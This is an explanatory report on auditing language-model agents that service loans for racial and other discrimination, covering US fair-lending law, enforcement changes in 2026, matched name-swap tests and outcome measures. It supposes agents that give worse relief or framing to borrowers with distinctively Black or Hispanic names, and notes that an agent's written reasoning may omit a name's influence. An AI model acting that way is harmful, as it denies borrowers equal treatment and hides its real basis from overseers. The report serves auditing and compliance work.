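# Auditing language model agents for discrimination in loan servicing

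## What servicing agents do, and why borrowers' race is not on file

Loan servicing is the work of managing a loan after the lender has made it. It includes sending bills, recording payments, answering the borrower's questions, collecting arrears and deciding what to do when a borrower cannot pay. Some lenders do this work themselves, and others hire a separate company, called a servicer. In the United States, both lenders and servicers have begun to hand parts of the work to agents. An agent here is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that reads account records and messages, drafts or sends replies, and uses software tools to take actions such as moving a due date.

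Federal law forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, known as protected attributes. An audit of a servicing agent tests whether the agent treats borrowers differently across groups defined by these attributes. Most servicers do not know their borrowers' race, and outside mortgage lending the law generally stops them from asking. But the agent works from names, addresses and letters, which often give a fair indication of race.

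### The work of a servicer

According to *Fair servicing in focus*, a guide for bank compliance staff (Woosley and Taylor, 2025), a servicer's tasks include communicating with borrowers, processing payments and refunds, charging or waiving fees, and reporting to credit bureaus, the companies that keep people's credit histories. If property backs the loan, the servicer also releases the collateral once the loan is repaid, or takes it through foreclosure on a house or repossession of a car. If a borrower is in difficulty, the servicer may grant a hardship plan, meaning any relief that defers, reduces or reschedules payments.

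Servicers harmed borrowers at these points long before they used agents. Federal examiners found that some had repossessed cars after the borrower had paid or the lender had granted more time. Some student-loan servicers failed to give borrowers accurate information about repayment plans tied to income. Woosley and Taylor report these as general failings and do not link them to race, but the student-loan example matters for an audit because a borrower who is never told about a plan can lose a good deal of money without being refused anything.

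### One borrower, step by step

A hypothetical borrower owes $14,200 on a car loan at 11% interest, with a monthly payment of $430. The borrower has missed two payments, the older of which was due 45 days ago, and writes through the servicer's website: "the warehouse cut my hours in October, I go back to full shifts next month, I can pay $250 now, please don't take the car." The servicer's policy allows a deferral, which moves up to two missed payments to the end of the loan. To qualify, a borrower must be less than 60 days late, have had no deferral in the past year, and face a "temporary hardship".

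The agent starts with the account record, which contains the borrower's payment history, name, address, date of birth, perhaps a preferred language, and the notes that staff typed after earlier calls. No field gives the borrower's race, but several of these items are cues, meaning information the agent can see that hints at a protected attribute. A language model's output can change with anything in its input, so two borrowers with the same payment history might get different replies because their surnames differ. The notes pose a different risk, because the agent also works from the words staff chose. An employee might have described one borrower as "evasive" and another, who behaved the same way, as "struggling".

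Then the agent reads the message to find the cause of the trouble, how long it will last and what the borrower can afford. *Constant AI launches Delinquency Shield for credit unions* (Bacudo, 2026) describes Nia, an agent that asks these questions. The product handles a request from the first conversation through to posting the agreed change on the account. The launch is evidence of how such a system works, but not of how many lenders use it. The car-loan borrower has answered all three questions in one sentence. If the borrower had written in Spanish, or in English with uncertain spelling, the agent might have missed an answer and asked again. Each extra exchange takes time, and this borrower has 15 days before the account is 60 days late and the deferral is no longer available.

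Two of the three conditions for deferral can be checked mechanically, since 45 is less than 60 and the record shows no deferral in the past year. The third, "temporary hardship", requires judgment. The agent could accept one borrower's word about returning to full shifts and ask another for a letter from the employer. It could also search the policy library badly when looking up the rules, and retrieve the deferral policy for one borrower and the script for collecting overdue payments for another.

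The agent then drafts the reply. Two replies can contain the same decision but present it differently. One might open with the deferral and explain how to accept it, while another opens with a warning about repossession and doesn't mention the deferral until the fourth paragraph. Replies can also differ in what they disclose. Extending a car loan can add interest and leave extra payments at the end of the term (PYMNTS, *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?*, 2026). For this borrower, two more months of interest on $14,200 comes to about $260. A borrower who knows this might pay the $250 now and defer less.

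The agent then offers the plan, a smaller one, or nothing. If it offers nothing, the reply may not look like a refusal. It may just thank the borrower for writing and ask for $860 by Friday. The borrower may not get a formal notice either. According to Woosley and Taylor, banking regulators apply the rules on written notice of a refusal to requests for changed loan terms, except when the borrower is already behind or in default. This borrower is 45 days late, so the exception applies. An auditor who wants to find withheld plans will therefore have to look in the production logs, which record what the agent read, wrote and did.

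Finally, the agent sends its reply and posts any change to the account, or it refers the case to a person. In the arrangement PYMNTS describes, staff review cases where the borrower still cannot afford the terms. Referral can help the borrower, because an employee may have authority to approve something the agent cannot, but it can also hurt, because the case may sit in a queue for a week. If the agent refers one group more often than another, the auditor cannot tell which group fared worse without knowing what the staff did and how long they took.

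### How far servicers have adopted agents

The largest figure comes from mortgages. Rocket Companies (2026), a large mortgage lender and servicer, told investors in August that its AI Voice system had handled more than 1 million inbound calls within three months of launch, and that staff would otherwise have had to handle over half of them. Rocket services 9.1 million loans, according to Pulse 2.0's *Rocket Companies* (2026), so that is roughly one call for every nine loans. But the count combines calls from borrowers who want a balance with calls from borrowers who have lost a job, and it does not show how often the system had any part in granting relief.

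Carrington, which services $200 billion in mortgages, made a deal in July 2026 to use agents from the technology company Kastle in its contact centres. Lee (2026) reported in *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal* that the agents would work either autonomously or as assistants to staff. Auditors should establish early which arrangement they are testing. When an employee edits an agent's draft before it goes out, both the employee and the model affect how the borrower is treated, so a test of the model alone covers only part of that treatment.

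Debt collectors may be adopting AI more slowly. Encore Capital Group, which buys and collects unpaid debts, was testing AI in spring 2026, but its managers cautioned investors that automated voice and collection work was not yet mature and faced regulatory limits. This comes from MarketBeat's *Encore Capital Group Q1 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's earnings call, so it deserves less weight than Rocket's own release.

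There is even less evidence about car loans and hardship plans. PYMNTS wrote in December 2026 that AI "is starting to handle parts of the loan workout process", meaning the negotiation over late or missed payments. Those parts include arranging payments under a lender's rules and helping borrowers choose a hardship programme. The cautious wording, "starting" and "parts", is probably accurate. Agents already talk to large numbers of borrowers, but it is unclear how many requests like the one in the car-loan case they settle without a person, which is the figure an auditor would most want.

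### Why the file has no race in it

A car-loan servicer cannot check its agent by comparing how many borrowers of each race got a deferral, because the lender never asked for borrowers' race. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars creditors from requesting or collecting information about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026) sets out these rules for examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that now writes them.

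Regulation B uses "applicant" for anyone who has asked for credit or already received it, and the regulation applies to collection procedures and changes of terms as well as to new loans. The CFPB manual also treats the right to defer payment of a debt as an extension of credit. The law therefore protects the borrower who is 45 days late from discrimination when they ask for a deferral. The limit on questions applies to this borrower too. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, the limit also covers "any other person in connection with a credit transaction", which would include someone who co-signed the loan.

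Regulators have kept this limit on purpose. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B before the Bureau existed, retained the ban for credit other than mortgages when it revised the rules in 2003. *Equal Credit Opportunity*, the Federal Reserve's notice of that revision, describes a prohibition on "inquiring about, or noting" characteristics such as race, so an employee who guesses a caller's race from an accent should not write the guess in the file. The ban makes some sense, because a lender that does not know a borrower's race will find it harder to act on it. But the lender also cannot easily check whether race made a difference. This tradeoff looks worse with an agent than it did with a paper form, because the model still receives cues about race while the people checking it have no record of race to sort by.

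There are exceptions. Creditors may ask when they need the information to monitor loans secured by real estate, or when a government body requires it for certain purposes. They may also ask as part of a self-test, which is a creditor's check of its own compliance, if the test meets the regulation's conditions. The car-loan servicer could in principle use the self-test exception to survey its borrowers, but those who answer may differ from those who don't, and people who are behind on a loan have reasons to ignore letters from their servicer.

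Mortgage servicers are more likely to have borrowers' race on file, but they may still lack it. The original lender usually recorded race, but lenders and servicers often sell the right to service a loan and do not always pass the data on. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, now require servicers to keep data on race, ethnicity, age, sex and preferred language, and to transfer the data when servicing changes hands. The requirement covers only loans made on or after March 1, 2023, so a mortgage from 2019 could reach its third servicer without any demographic data. Woosley and Taylor see the share of servicing records with demographic data rising, but still expect most analyses to depend on proxies such as BISG, which estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity from a borrower's surname and address.

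Other protected attributes are easier to find. The date of birth, for example, is usually on file, so an auditor can compare older and younger borrowers directly. The agent can read it too, which is a risk because the law restricts how creditors use age. According to the CFPB manual, only a scoring system that meets set statistical standards may use age directly as a predictor, and even then it may not count old age against anyone. Every other method counts as "judgmental" and may consider age only in narrow ways, for instance to favour an elderly applicant. An agent that weighs a borrower's letter would be hard to fit into the statistical category.

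Marital status may be on file as well, since a creditor can ask about it when property, here a car, secures the loan. Borrowers can also reveal protected information unprompted. Someone who explains that their only income is a disability benefit has told the agent that their income comes from public assistance, and the Act forbids discrimination on that ground too.

### Two questions for the audit

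With race missing from the records, an auditor has two separate questions to answer. The first is whether changing only a cue, such as the name on a file, changes what the agent does. The second is whether real groups of borrowers receive different treatment. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Suppose an agent grants deferrals to 80% of borrowers who attach proof of hardship, such as a pay slip, and to 40% of those who do not. If 75% of white borrowers and 50% of Black borrowers attach proof, then 70% of white borrowers get a deferral (three quarters at 80% and one quarter at 40%), compared with 60% of Black borrowers. The agent ignores names, so changing a borrower's name would not change any decision, but the groups' deferral rates would still differ by ten percentage points.

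Now suppose a second servicer's agent uses the same rates for white borrowers but lowers each by ten points, to 70% and 30%, when the name on the file is distinctively Black. Assume for simplicity that all Black borrowers and no white borrowers have such names. At this servicer, Black borrowers attach proof 75% of the time and white borrowers 50%, so both groups get deferrals 60% of the time. Comparing the totals would show no difference, although every Black borrower has a ten-point lower chance of a deferral than a white borrower with an otherwise identical file.

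The agent that reacts to names raises the issue of disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The agent that ignores names raises the issue of disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Much would depend on whether the servicer has a good reason to give proof so much weight. An auditor can test whether an agent reacts to names without knowing anyone's race, by writing the test files and choosing the names, but comparing real borrowers requires some estimate of their race.

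## What the law prohibits and which test applies

The main federal law against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and extended it to race and other attributes in 1976. For almost fifty years Regulation B treated both disparate treatment and disparate impact as possible violations, but since July 21, 2026 it has recognised only disparate treatment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act itself covers disparate impact. Other federal and state laws still do, so which test applies to a servicer depends partly on what kind of loan it services and where.

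### How ECOA applies after the loan is made

ECOA applies to the car-loan borrower's request for a deferral just as it applies to an application for a new loan. The CFPB's view is that a creditor also violates the Act if it discriminates when approving or denying other loan modifications. Its July 2026 manual for examiners gives the examples of a lower interest rate, a longer term, and adding unpaid interest to the balance.

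The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023), lists giving borrowers different information or services on a prohibited basis as forbidden conduct. It also bars lenders from treating borrowers differently on such a basis when servicing a loan or "invoking default remedies", which for a car loan would mean repossession. ECOA does not require lenders to help borrowers who fall behind, but according to the OCC, a bank that offers such help must do so without discrimination.

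Regulation B applies to "creditors", which include anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including decisions about terms. A hired servicer with authority to grant deferrals probably qualifies, while a company that only posts payments may not. Either way, if the lender is a bank, the OCC holds its management responsible for legal compliance even when another company does the work. A bank that rents its servicing agent from a software vendor should expect the same treatment.

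The 2026 rule also narrowed Regulation B's limits on what creditors may tell borrowers. Previously, a creditor violated them by making a statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. Now a statement violates them only if the creditor knows or should know that it would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected attribute. A reply that opens with a warning about repossession and mentions the deferral only in the fourth paragraph would be hard to challenge under the new wording, because it contains no hint about race. But if the agent sends that version mainly to borrowers with Hispanic surnames, the pattern could still be disparate treatment.

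### Overt and comparative evidence

A borrower or regulator can prove disparate treatment with overt evidence, meaning a statement or policy that openly takes a protected attribute into account. One of the OCC's examples is a bank that offered credit cards with limits of $750 for people aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for people over 30. A stated preference can be enough even if nobody acts on it, as in the OCC's example of a loan officer who tells a customer that the bank dislikes lending to Native Americans but has to obey the law.

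An agent can also produce this kind of evidence, because some servicers store the notes it writes while working through a case. If the notes on the car-loan borrower included a line such as "Hispanic surname, likely to need a simpler plan", an investigator would have evidence similar to the loan officer's remark. Most agents will not write such a line, either because the name had no influence or because it did and the written reasoning omits this.

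The more common route is comparative evidence, which shows that a creditor treated similar people differently and has no good explanation. The OCC gives the example of two couples who apply for car loans and have adverse entries in their credit reports. The bank discusses the report with the white couple, learns that a court judgment against them no longer stands, and approves the loan. It refuses the Black couple without giving them the same chance to explain their report.

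A servicing agent routinely makes decisions like the bank's in the example. According to the OCC, disparate treatment is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because staff have discretion to suggest solutions and overlook weaknesses. The car-loan borrower is in this position because the deferral depends on a judgment about "temporary hardship". An agent that asks one borrower a follow-up question and sends another a demand for $860 does much the same as the bank in the example.

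Creditors can answer evidence that they treated one borrower worse than another by pointing to a legitimate difference between the two. When human staff handled the accounts, creditors can usually find one, because no two real borrowers have identical records. When an agent handles them, an auditor can remove this defence by running the same file twice with only the name changed. This test shows how the agent behaves, but the files are invented and nobody was denied anything, so a borrower who sues will still need to show that the agent treated them worse.

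### The three steps of disparate impact

Disparate impact comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones. When Congress extended ECOA in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts should use *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve then put an "effects test" into Regulation B. Under the old text, reprinted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the creditor did not intend to discriminate. The exception was a practice that met a legitimate business need the creditor could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

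The test has three steps. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The creditor must then show that the practice serves a real business need. If the creditor does so, the complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the need about as well.

For the agent that ignores names but favours borrowers who attach proof of hardship, the practice is the weight it gives to attachments, and the gap is the ten percentage points between white and Black borrowers' deferral rates. The servicer might answer that borrowers with proof are more likely to resume payments, and it would need data from its own accounts to support this. A borrower could reply that the agent should ask everyone for a pay slip before deciding, since many people with proof never thought to attach it.

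Bank examiners followed a more detailed version of the test in Part III.J of the Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures, which federal regulators issued jointly in 2009. Examiners needed more than a gap in the figures to start a case. They first had to identify a specific policy, clearly enough to tell what the bank would need to change, and confirm that it was neutral on its face. They then looked for a difference between groups too large to put down to chance, and for a causal link to the policy that was more than speculation. Finally, the policy had to lack a clear rationale, or there had to be an equally effective alternative that would reduce the difference between groups. If all these conditions were met, examiners asked the bank to justify the policy and assessed its answer. The justification could include cost and profitability but could not be hypothetical.

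The OCC's handbook gives two examples of policies that might raise the issue. One is refusing to make home loans under $60,000, which could exclude people in areas where houses are cheap. The other is comparing applicants' gross incomes without adjusting for tax-free income, which could hurt elderly and disabled people.

Both are written rules that an examiner can read. When an agent decides, the "specific policy" is harder to identify. The servicer's instructions may mention only "temporary hardship", and the extra weight on attachments may come from the model, from the way the software presents attachments to it, or from both. In employment cases, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a worker challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The old commentary to Regulation B cited that statute, so a court might accept the same approach for an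 agent. An auditor who can trace the gap to one instruction will still have a stronger case, and the servicer will know what to fix.

### Two settlements over help for borrowers in arrears

Most well-known lending cases concern who gets a loan and at what price, but two federal settlements dealt with relief for borrowers who had fallen behind on payments. Both involved a cue that a language model agent might read today.

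In June 2014 the CFPB and the Department of Justice settled with GE Capital Retail Bank, a credit-card issuer now called Synchrony Bank. They alleged that between 2009 and 2012 the bank had withheld two offers for people with overdue balances from customers who had asked for communication in Spanish or had a mailing address in Puerto Rico, even if they met the other conditions. One offer gave an account credit in return for a payment, and the other forgave part of the balance if the customer paid the rest. The bank agreed to provide about $169 million in relief to some 108,000 borrowers.

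The CFPB's broader August 2017 order against two American Express banks concerned customers in Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and other territories, as well as some who preferred Spanish. The Bureau found that these customers had faced higher interest rates, stricter credit cutoffs and less debt forgiveness than other customers. This treatment affected more than 200,000 people over at least ten years, and the banks paid them roughly $95 million. American Express and GE Capital had both reported their own problems, and the Bureau imposed no civil penalty for the discrimination in either case.

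Both cases ended without a trial, so no court tested the agencies' reasoning, but they are still the closest precedents for the car-loan case. The GE Capital case concerned which customers received an offer. Preferred language was one of the deciding factors, and a servicing agent may also find it on file.

### The position in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The OCC responded on July 14, 2025 by removing disparate impact from its handbook, and it no longer examines banks for it or enforces the standard. The CFPB wrote the policy into Regulation B with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that came out on April 22, 2026 and took effect 90 days later. CFPB examiners still use the 2009 procedures for disparate treatment but have dropped Part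 III.J.

| Law | Products covered | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB and OCC enforce it | All credit, including car loans | Disparate treatment only | OCC change July 14, 2025; CFPB rule effective July 21, 2026; two suits pending |
| ECOA, in borrowers' own lawsuits | All credit | Disparate treatment; disparate impact disputed | No Supreme Court ruling |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Both | Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 2015; federal housing department has proposed repealing its own rule |
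| Section 1981 of the federal civil rights statutes | Contracts generally, including loans | Intentional race discrimination | In force |
| New York Executive Law, section 296-a | Credit | Both, according to the state's financial regulator | In force |
| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Housing, lending and other fields | Both | State rule adopted December 2025; mortgage bankers have sued |
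| Maryland fair housing law | Housing | Both | Strengthened May 2026 |

Under the new Regulation B, a creditor can still be liable for using neutral criteria if they act as proxies for a protected attribute and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A servicer that refused deferrals in certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers would violate this rule, but one that chose the same postcodes because borrowers there default more often probably would not, whatever the racial effect.

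Mortgage servicers can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy, build or repair a home. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows such claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its regulation on how these claims work (HUD, 2026). In August, HUD described the removal as still a proposal and reopened comments for 60 days (HUD, 2026). Even a final repeal would leave the 2015 decision standing, because HUD proposes to leave the interpretation of the Act to the courts. However, HUD has already shifted its own enforcement by issuing a memorandum in September 2025 that gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate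 Impact Liability*.

The Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans, so a car-loan borrower would have to look to state law for a settled basis for a disparate-impact claim. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some statute against credit discrimination, but the statutes differ in the products and groups they cover, and not all of them reach disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded creditors in a letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included a failure to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. That case concerned new loans, but a state official could try the same argument against an agent that handles requests for relief.

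A national servicer will therefore find it hard to give up the analysis. Some industry commenters made this point to the CFPB before it finished the rule, and asked it to confirm that creditors may still use proxy methods, such as estimating race from surnames and addresses, to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. The rule does not prohibit proxy methods, but a servicer that uses them has no assurance from the Bureau that it may do so.

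### The dispute over the CFPB's rule

Two groups of plaintiffs want federal courts to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC on May 27, 2026 (No. 1:26-cv-01820), along with Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The consultancies say they have lost work because of the rule, and the National Consumer Law Center, which published the critical article on it, represents the Massachusetts plaintiffs, so both have a stake in the outcome. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

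The main disagreement is over what ECOA means by prohibiting discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The CFPB reads this as a ban on acting for a prohibited reason. It points out that the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", while ECOA does not. The plaintiffs reply, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), that the Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate in their effects, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind.

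In its 2015 housing decision, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under both sections it considered, even though one of them, on home loans and similar transactions, has no language about effects. This looks like good support for reading ECOA the same way. The CFPB answers that neighboring sections do suggest such claims, including an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the law did not allow them. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, protect creditors that openly consider attributes such as age or marital status, which would otherwise be disparate treatment.

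The 1976 Senate report states explicitly that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives this history little weight because a committee report is not law and a failed bill reveals little about what Congress as a whole believed. It also argues that fear of liability may push creditors to consider race when they set policies, which the Act is meant to prevent and which might violate the Constitution. Opponents told the CFPB that it had offered no examples of lenders doing this.

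Lower courts have mostly favoured the plaintiffs' reading, though with little analysis. In *Miller v. American Express* (1982), a federal appeals court ruled for a widow whose card the company had cancelled automatically when her husband died. Another appeals court also accepted disparate impact under ECOA, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), written by lawyers for Consumer Finance Monitor, predicts that the trial and appeals courts in Washington will allow these claims if they reach the question. It foresees "strong headwinds" at the Supreme Court, and suggests that the administration may have wanted a case it could take there.

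The courts might never decide what the Act means, because a judge could strike down the rule over the way the CFPB made it. That would restore the old text of Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance also argues that the 32-day comment period, which ran over Thanksgiving, was too short, that the Bureau's analysis of costs was thin, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. The CFPB regards the roughly 64,500 comments it received as proof that people had enough time.

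Borrowers can argue now, without waiting for either case, that ECOA covers disparate impact in spite of the rule. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency. The servicer would have a defence, because ECOA protects creditors that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. It is uncertain how far this defence would cover an agent's decisions after July 2026, and it would not apply to claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act.

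### When an agent reacts to a name and nobody intended it

The boundary of disparate treatment now matters more because disparate treatment is the only form of discrimination that the CFPB and the OCC still pursue. For example, an agent may be ten percentage points less likely to grant a deferral when the name on an otherwise identical file is distinctively Black, even though no one at the servicer asked for this. The model presumably learned the association from the text its developer trained it on.

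The OCC's definition of disparate treatment seems to cover the case, because proof does not require "prejudice or a conscious intention to discriminate". An employee who was harsher with Black borrowers without realising it would fall within this definition, and it would be odd if the bank could escape liability by replacing the employee with software. But intent still matters to the OCC, which treats an unexplained difference as a sign of it, reasoning that if a bank has no legitimate explanation, race is the likely one. A servicer using a model can explain the difference by saying that the model learned a statistical pattern. This probably does not help the servicer, because the pattern is an association with race, which is hardly a legitimate reason to refuse a deferral.

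The CFPB's wording gives the servicer a better argument. People of any race can have any name. The servicer sends every message through the same model with the same instructions, which looks like a neutral practice. At most, the name has become a proxy for race. Under the 2026 rule, a proxy is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a group, and nobody here had that intention.

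That argument is weakest in its claim that the practice is neutral. The CFPB's exception concerns "facially neutral criteria", such as a minimum credit score, which a lender can state in advance and apply to everyone. The agent has no such criterion. It gives different answers to two borrowers with the same arrears, job and letter who differ only in a feature that signals race and has no bearing on whether they can resume payments. This is more naturally described as different treatment because of race than as a neutral rule with uneven effects. The servicer's position would be stronger if the agent reacted to something with a plausible link to the decision, such as missing proof of hardship or a letter too unclear to follow.

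Some commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment. The CFPB refused, saying that courts should decide what evidence is enough. A private plaintiff could therefore offer the results of a matched test and ask a judge to infer intent from them. No court appears to have ruled on this question for a language model, and the present CFPB may not want to bring such a case.

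Once the servicer knows about the ten-point difference, failing to correct it could also be used as evidence of intent. Suppose its audit finds the difference in March, but it leaves the agent running until September because a fix would be expensive. A plaintiff would quote the CFPB's statement, from a passage on punitive damages, that even reckless disregard for the law "is a form of intentional behavior". The servicer might cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, in which the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect and not merely in spite of it. But *Feeney* concerned a law that was neutral on its face, so the servicer would first have to show that its agent is neutral too. Correcting the agent in March would be much safer.

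### The self-test privilege

A servicer might avoid testing for discrimination because the results could be used against it. Congress tried to reduce this concern in 1996 by adding a privilege for self-tests to ECOA. If a creditor meets the privilege's conditions, neither borrowers nor regulators can obtain or use the results in a case or examination under the Act.

Section 1002.15 of Regulation B defines a self-test narrowly. The creditor must design and use it specifically to check compliance with ECOA, and it must produce information that cannot be found in or derived from loan files or other records of credit transactions. The traditional example is a lender that sends people posing as applicants to its branches. A matched test of an agent fits the definition quite well, because the agent's replies to invented borrowers do not exist until someone runs the test. An analysis of which real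 borrowers got deferrals does not fit, because it uses records the servicer already has. Adding race estimates to those records would probably not change this, because the estimates come from names and addresses on file.

The privilege also requires the creditor to take appropriate corrective action if the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred. This means looking for the violation's cause and dealing with its effects. The creditor loses the privilege if it discloses the results voluntarily, for example to reassure investors, or relies on them to defend itself. The privilege covers only the report and results, so a regulator can still learn that a test took place, what it covered and how the creditor carried it out.

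The 2026 rule may have narrowed the privilege indirectly. To qualify, a self-test has to check compliance with ECOA, and if the Act does not cover disparate impact, as the CFPB now maintains, a test for disparate impact alone may no longer qualify. Matched tests look for disparate treatment, so they should be unaffected. Servicers often have their lawyers commission the analysis of real accounts, hoping that attorney–client privilege will protect the findings. That privilege can protect the lawyers' advice and some of the analysis, but not the underlying loan records, which an opponent could obtain and analyse again.

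## Choosing the outcomes and scoring the messages

A servicing agent produces account actions, such as a posted deferral, and written replies. To compare groups of borrowers, an auditor first has to turn both into outcomes with fixed values, such as whether the agent offered a deferral or how many hours it took to send its first reply. One outcome is rarely enough, because an agent might offer deferrals to two groups at the same rate but ask one of them for more documents and charge it more late fees.

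Checking many outcomes makes a false finding of discrimination more likely. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an agent that treats everyone alike still has about a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Auditors can reduce this risk by naming a few main outcomes in writing before seeing any results, and treating differences in the others as leads for further testing.

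### Decisions about the account

The mortgage rules are a good starting point because they divide a request for help into steps with deadlines. Regulation X, the main federal regulation on mortgage servicing, calls this process "loss mitigation", which covers hardship plans and other alternatives to foreclosure. Section 1024.41 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the servicer five business days to tell the borrower in writing whether an application is complete and, if not, what is missing, provided the application arrives at least 45 days before a foreclosure sale. If the servicer has a complete application more than 37 days before a sale, the same section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires it to evaluate the borrower for every available option and send a written decision within 30 days.

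The servicer must also make a reasonable effort to obtain missing documents, and it generally cannot make an offer based on an incomplete application. Small servicers are exempt from these duties (Federal Register, 2020). In an older round of examinations, the CFPB found servicers asking for unnecessary documents, or for documents borrowers had already sent. Some took several weeks to specify what was missing (Banking Exchange's *CFPB weighs in on mortgage servicing*). An auditor can count how often an agent commits each of these failures.

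Whether the agent treats a request as complete affects every later figure, so the count should start with the borrower's first message asking for help. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black borrowers ask for help. The agent treats 80 of the white borrowers' requests as complete and grants 60, and it treats 50 of the Black borrowers' requests as complete and grants 40. Black borrowers then have a slightly higher approval rate among complete requests (80% against 75%) but a much lower one among everyone who asked (40% against 60%).

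The CFPB's *Mortgage Servicing Examination Procedures* (2026) add checks on how servicers carry out these steps. In Module 7, examiners check whether collections staff transfer borrowers to the staff who handle hardship plans. In Module 8, they look for offers that reach borrowers after, or just before, the offer's deadline, and for refusals that allow less than 14 days to appeal. They also look at how much discretion employees have over relief and fees. Module 9 covers foreclosure, including whether servicers foreclose on people who are keeping to an agreed plan. The July 2026 edition no longer has the section on disparate impact in loss mitigation that appeared in 2016.

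Regulation X does not apply to car loans, but most of the steps have an equivalent.

| Decision | What to record | In the car-loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request complete? | Yes or no; documents requested; number of follow-up questions | Whether the agent asks for an employer's letter |
| Which plan? | Type, amount, length, interest rate, total cost | Two payments deferred, one, or none |
| How long did it take? | Hours to first reply; days to decision | Days left before the 60-day limit |
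| Which fees? | Fees charged; waivers mentioned, requested and granted | Late fees on the two missed payments |
| Did a person take over? | Reason, waiting time and final result | Whether staff decided before day 60 |
| Did the account move to collection, repossession or foreclosure? | Date and days late at referral | Whether a repossession order went out |
| Could the borrower appeal or ask again? | Whether the reply explained how; result | Whether a second request succeeded |

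Different kinds of plan are hard to rank. Woosley and Taylor suggest checking whether some groups of mortgage borrowers receive less valuable relief, such as a longer term instead of a lower interest rate. For the car-loan borrower, a simple measure is the amount due in the next 30 days. With a full deferral this is $430, the next regular payment. Without a plan it is $1,290, because the two missed payments are also due. The auditor should also record the plan's total cost.

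Fee waivers need the same care as completeness, because an agent that grants every waiver request looks fair even if it mentions waivers only to some borrowers. *Fair Servicing*, an article by the lending-compliance software company RATA Associates, calls fees the item that servicers most often overlook. It also points out that the usual comparison of approvals with refusals cannot show that one borrower waited 71 days and another 34. Waiting times need their own analysis, which should include requests still open on the audit date, because dropping them would hide the longest waits.

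The agent's reply may also not match the account. If an agent writes that it has deferred two payments but its call to the account software fails, the borrower will stop worrying while the loan continues towards repossession. Whether the agent promised a plan and whether the plan was posted to the account are therefore separate outcomes.

### Properties of the reply

What a borrower gets depends partly on which options the reply names, whether its amounts and dates are right, what it asks the borrower to send, and any deadline it gives. Courtesy, sympathy and formality mostly affect tone. An agent's replies to different groups may differ more in tone than in access to help. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a LLaMA model never refused to advise users of any identity tested, but their tone and framing varied with the identity. If everything is combined into one score,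 an auditor could mistake a difference in warmth for a difference in relief, or the reverse.

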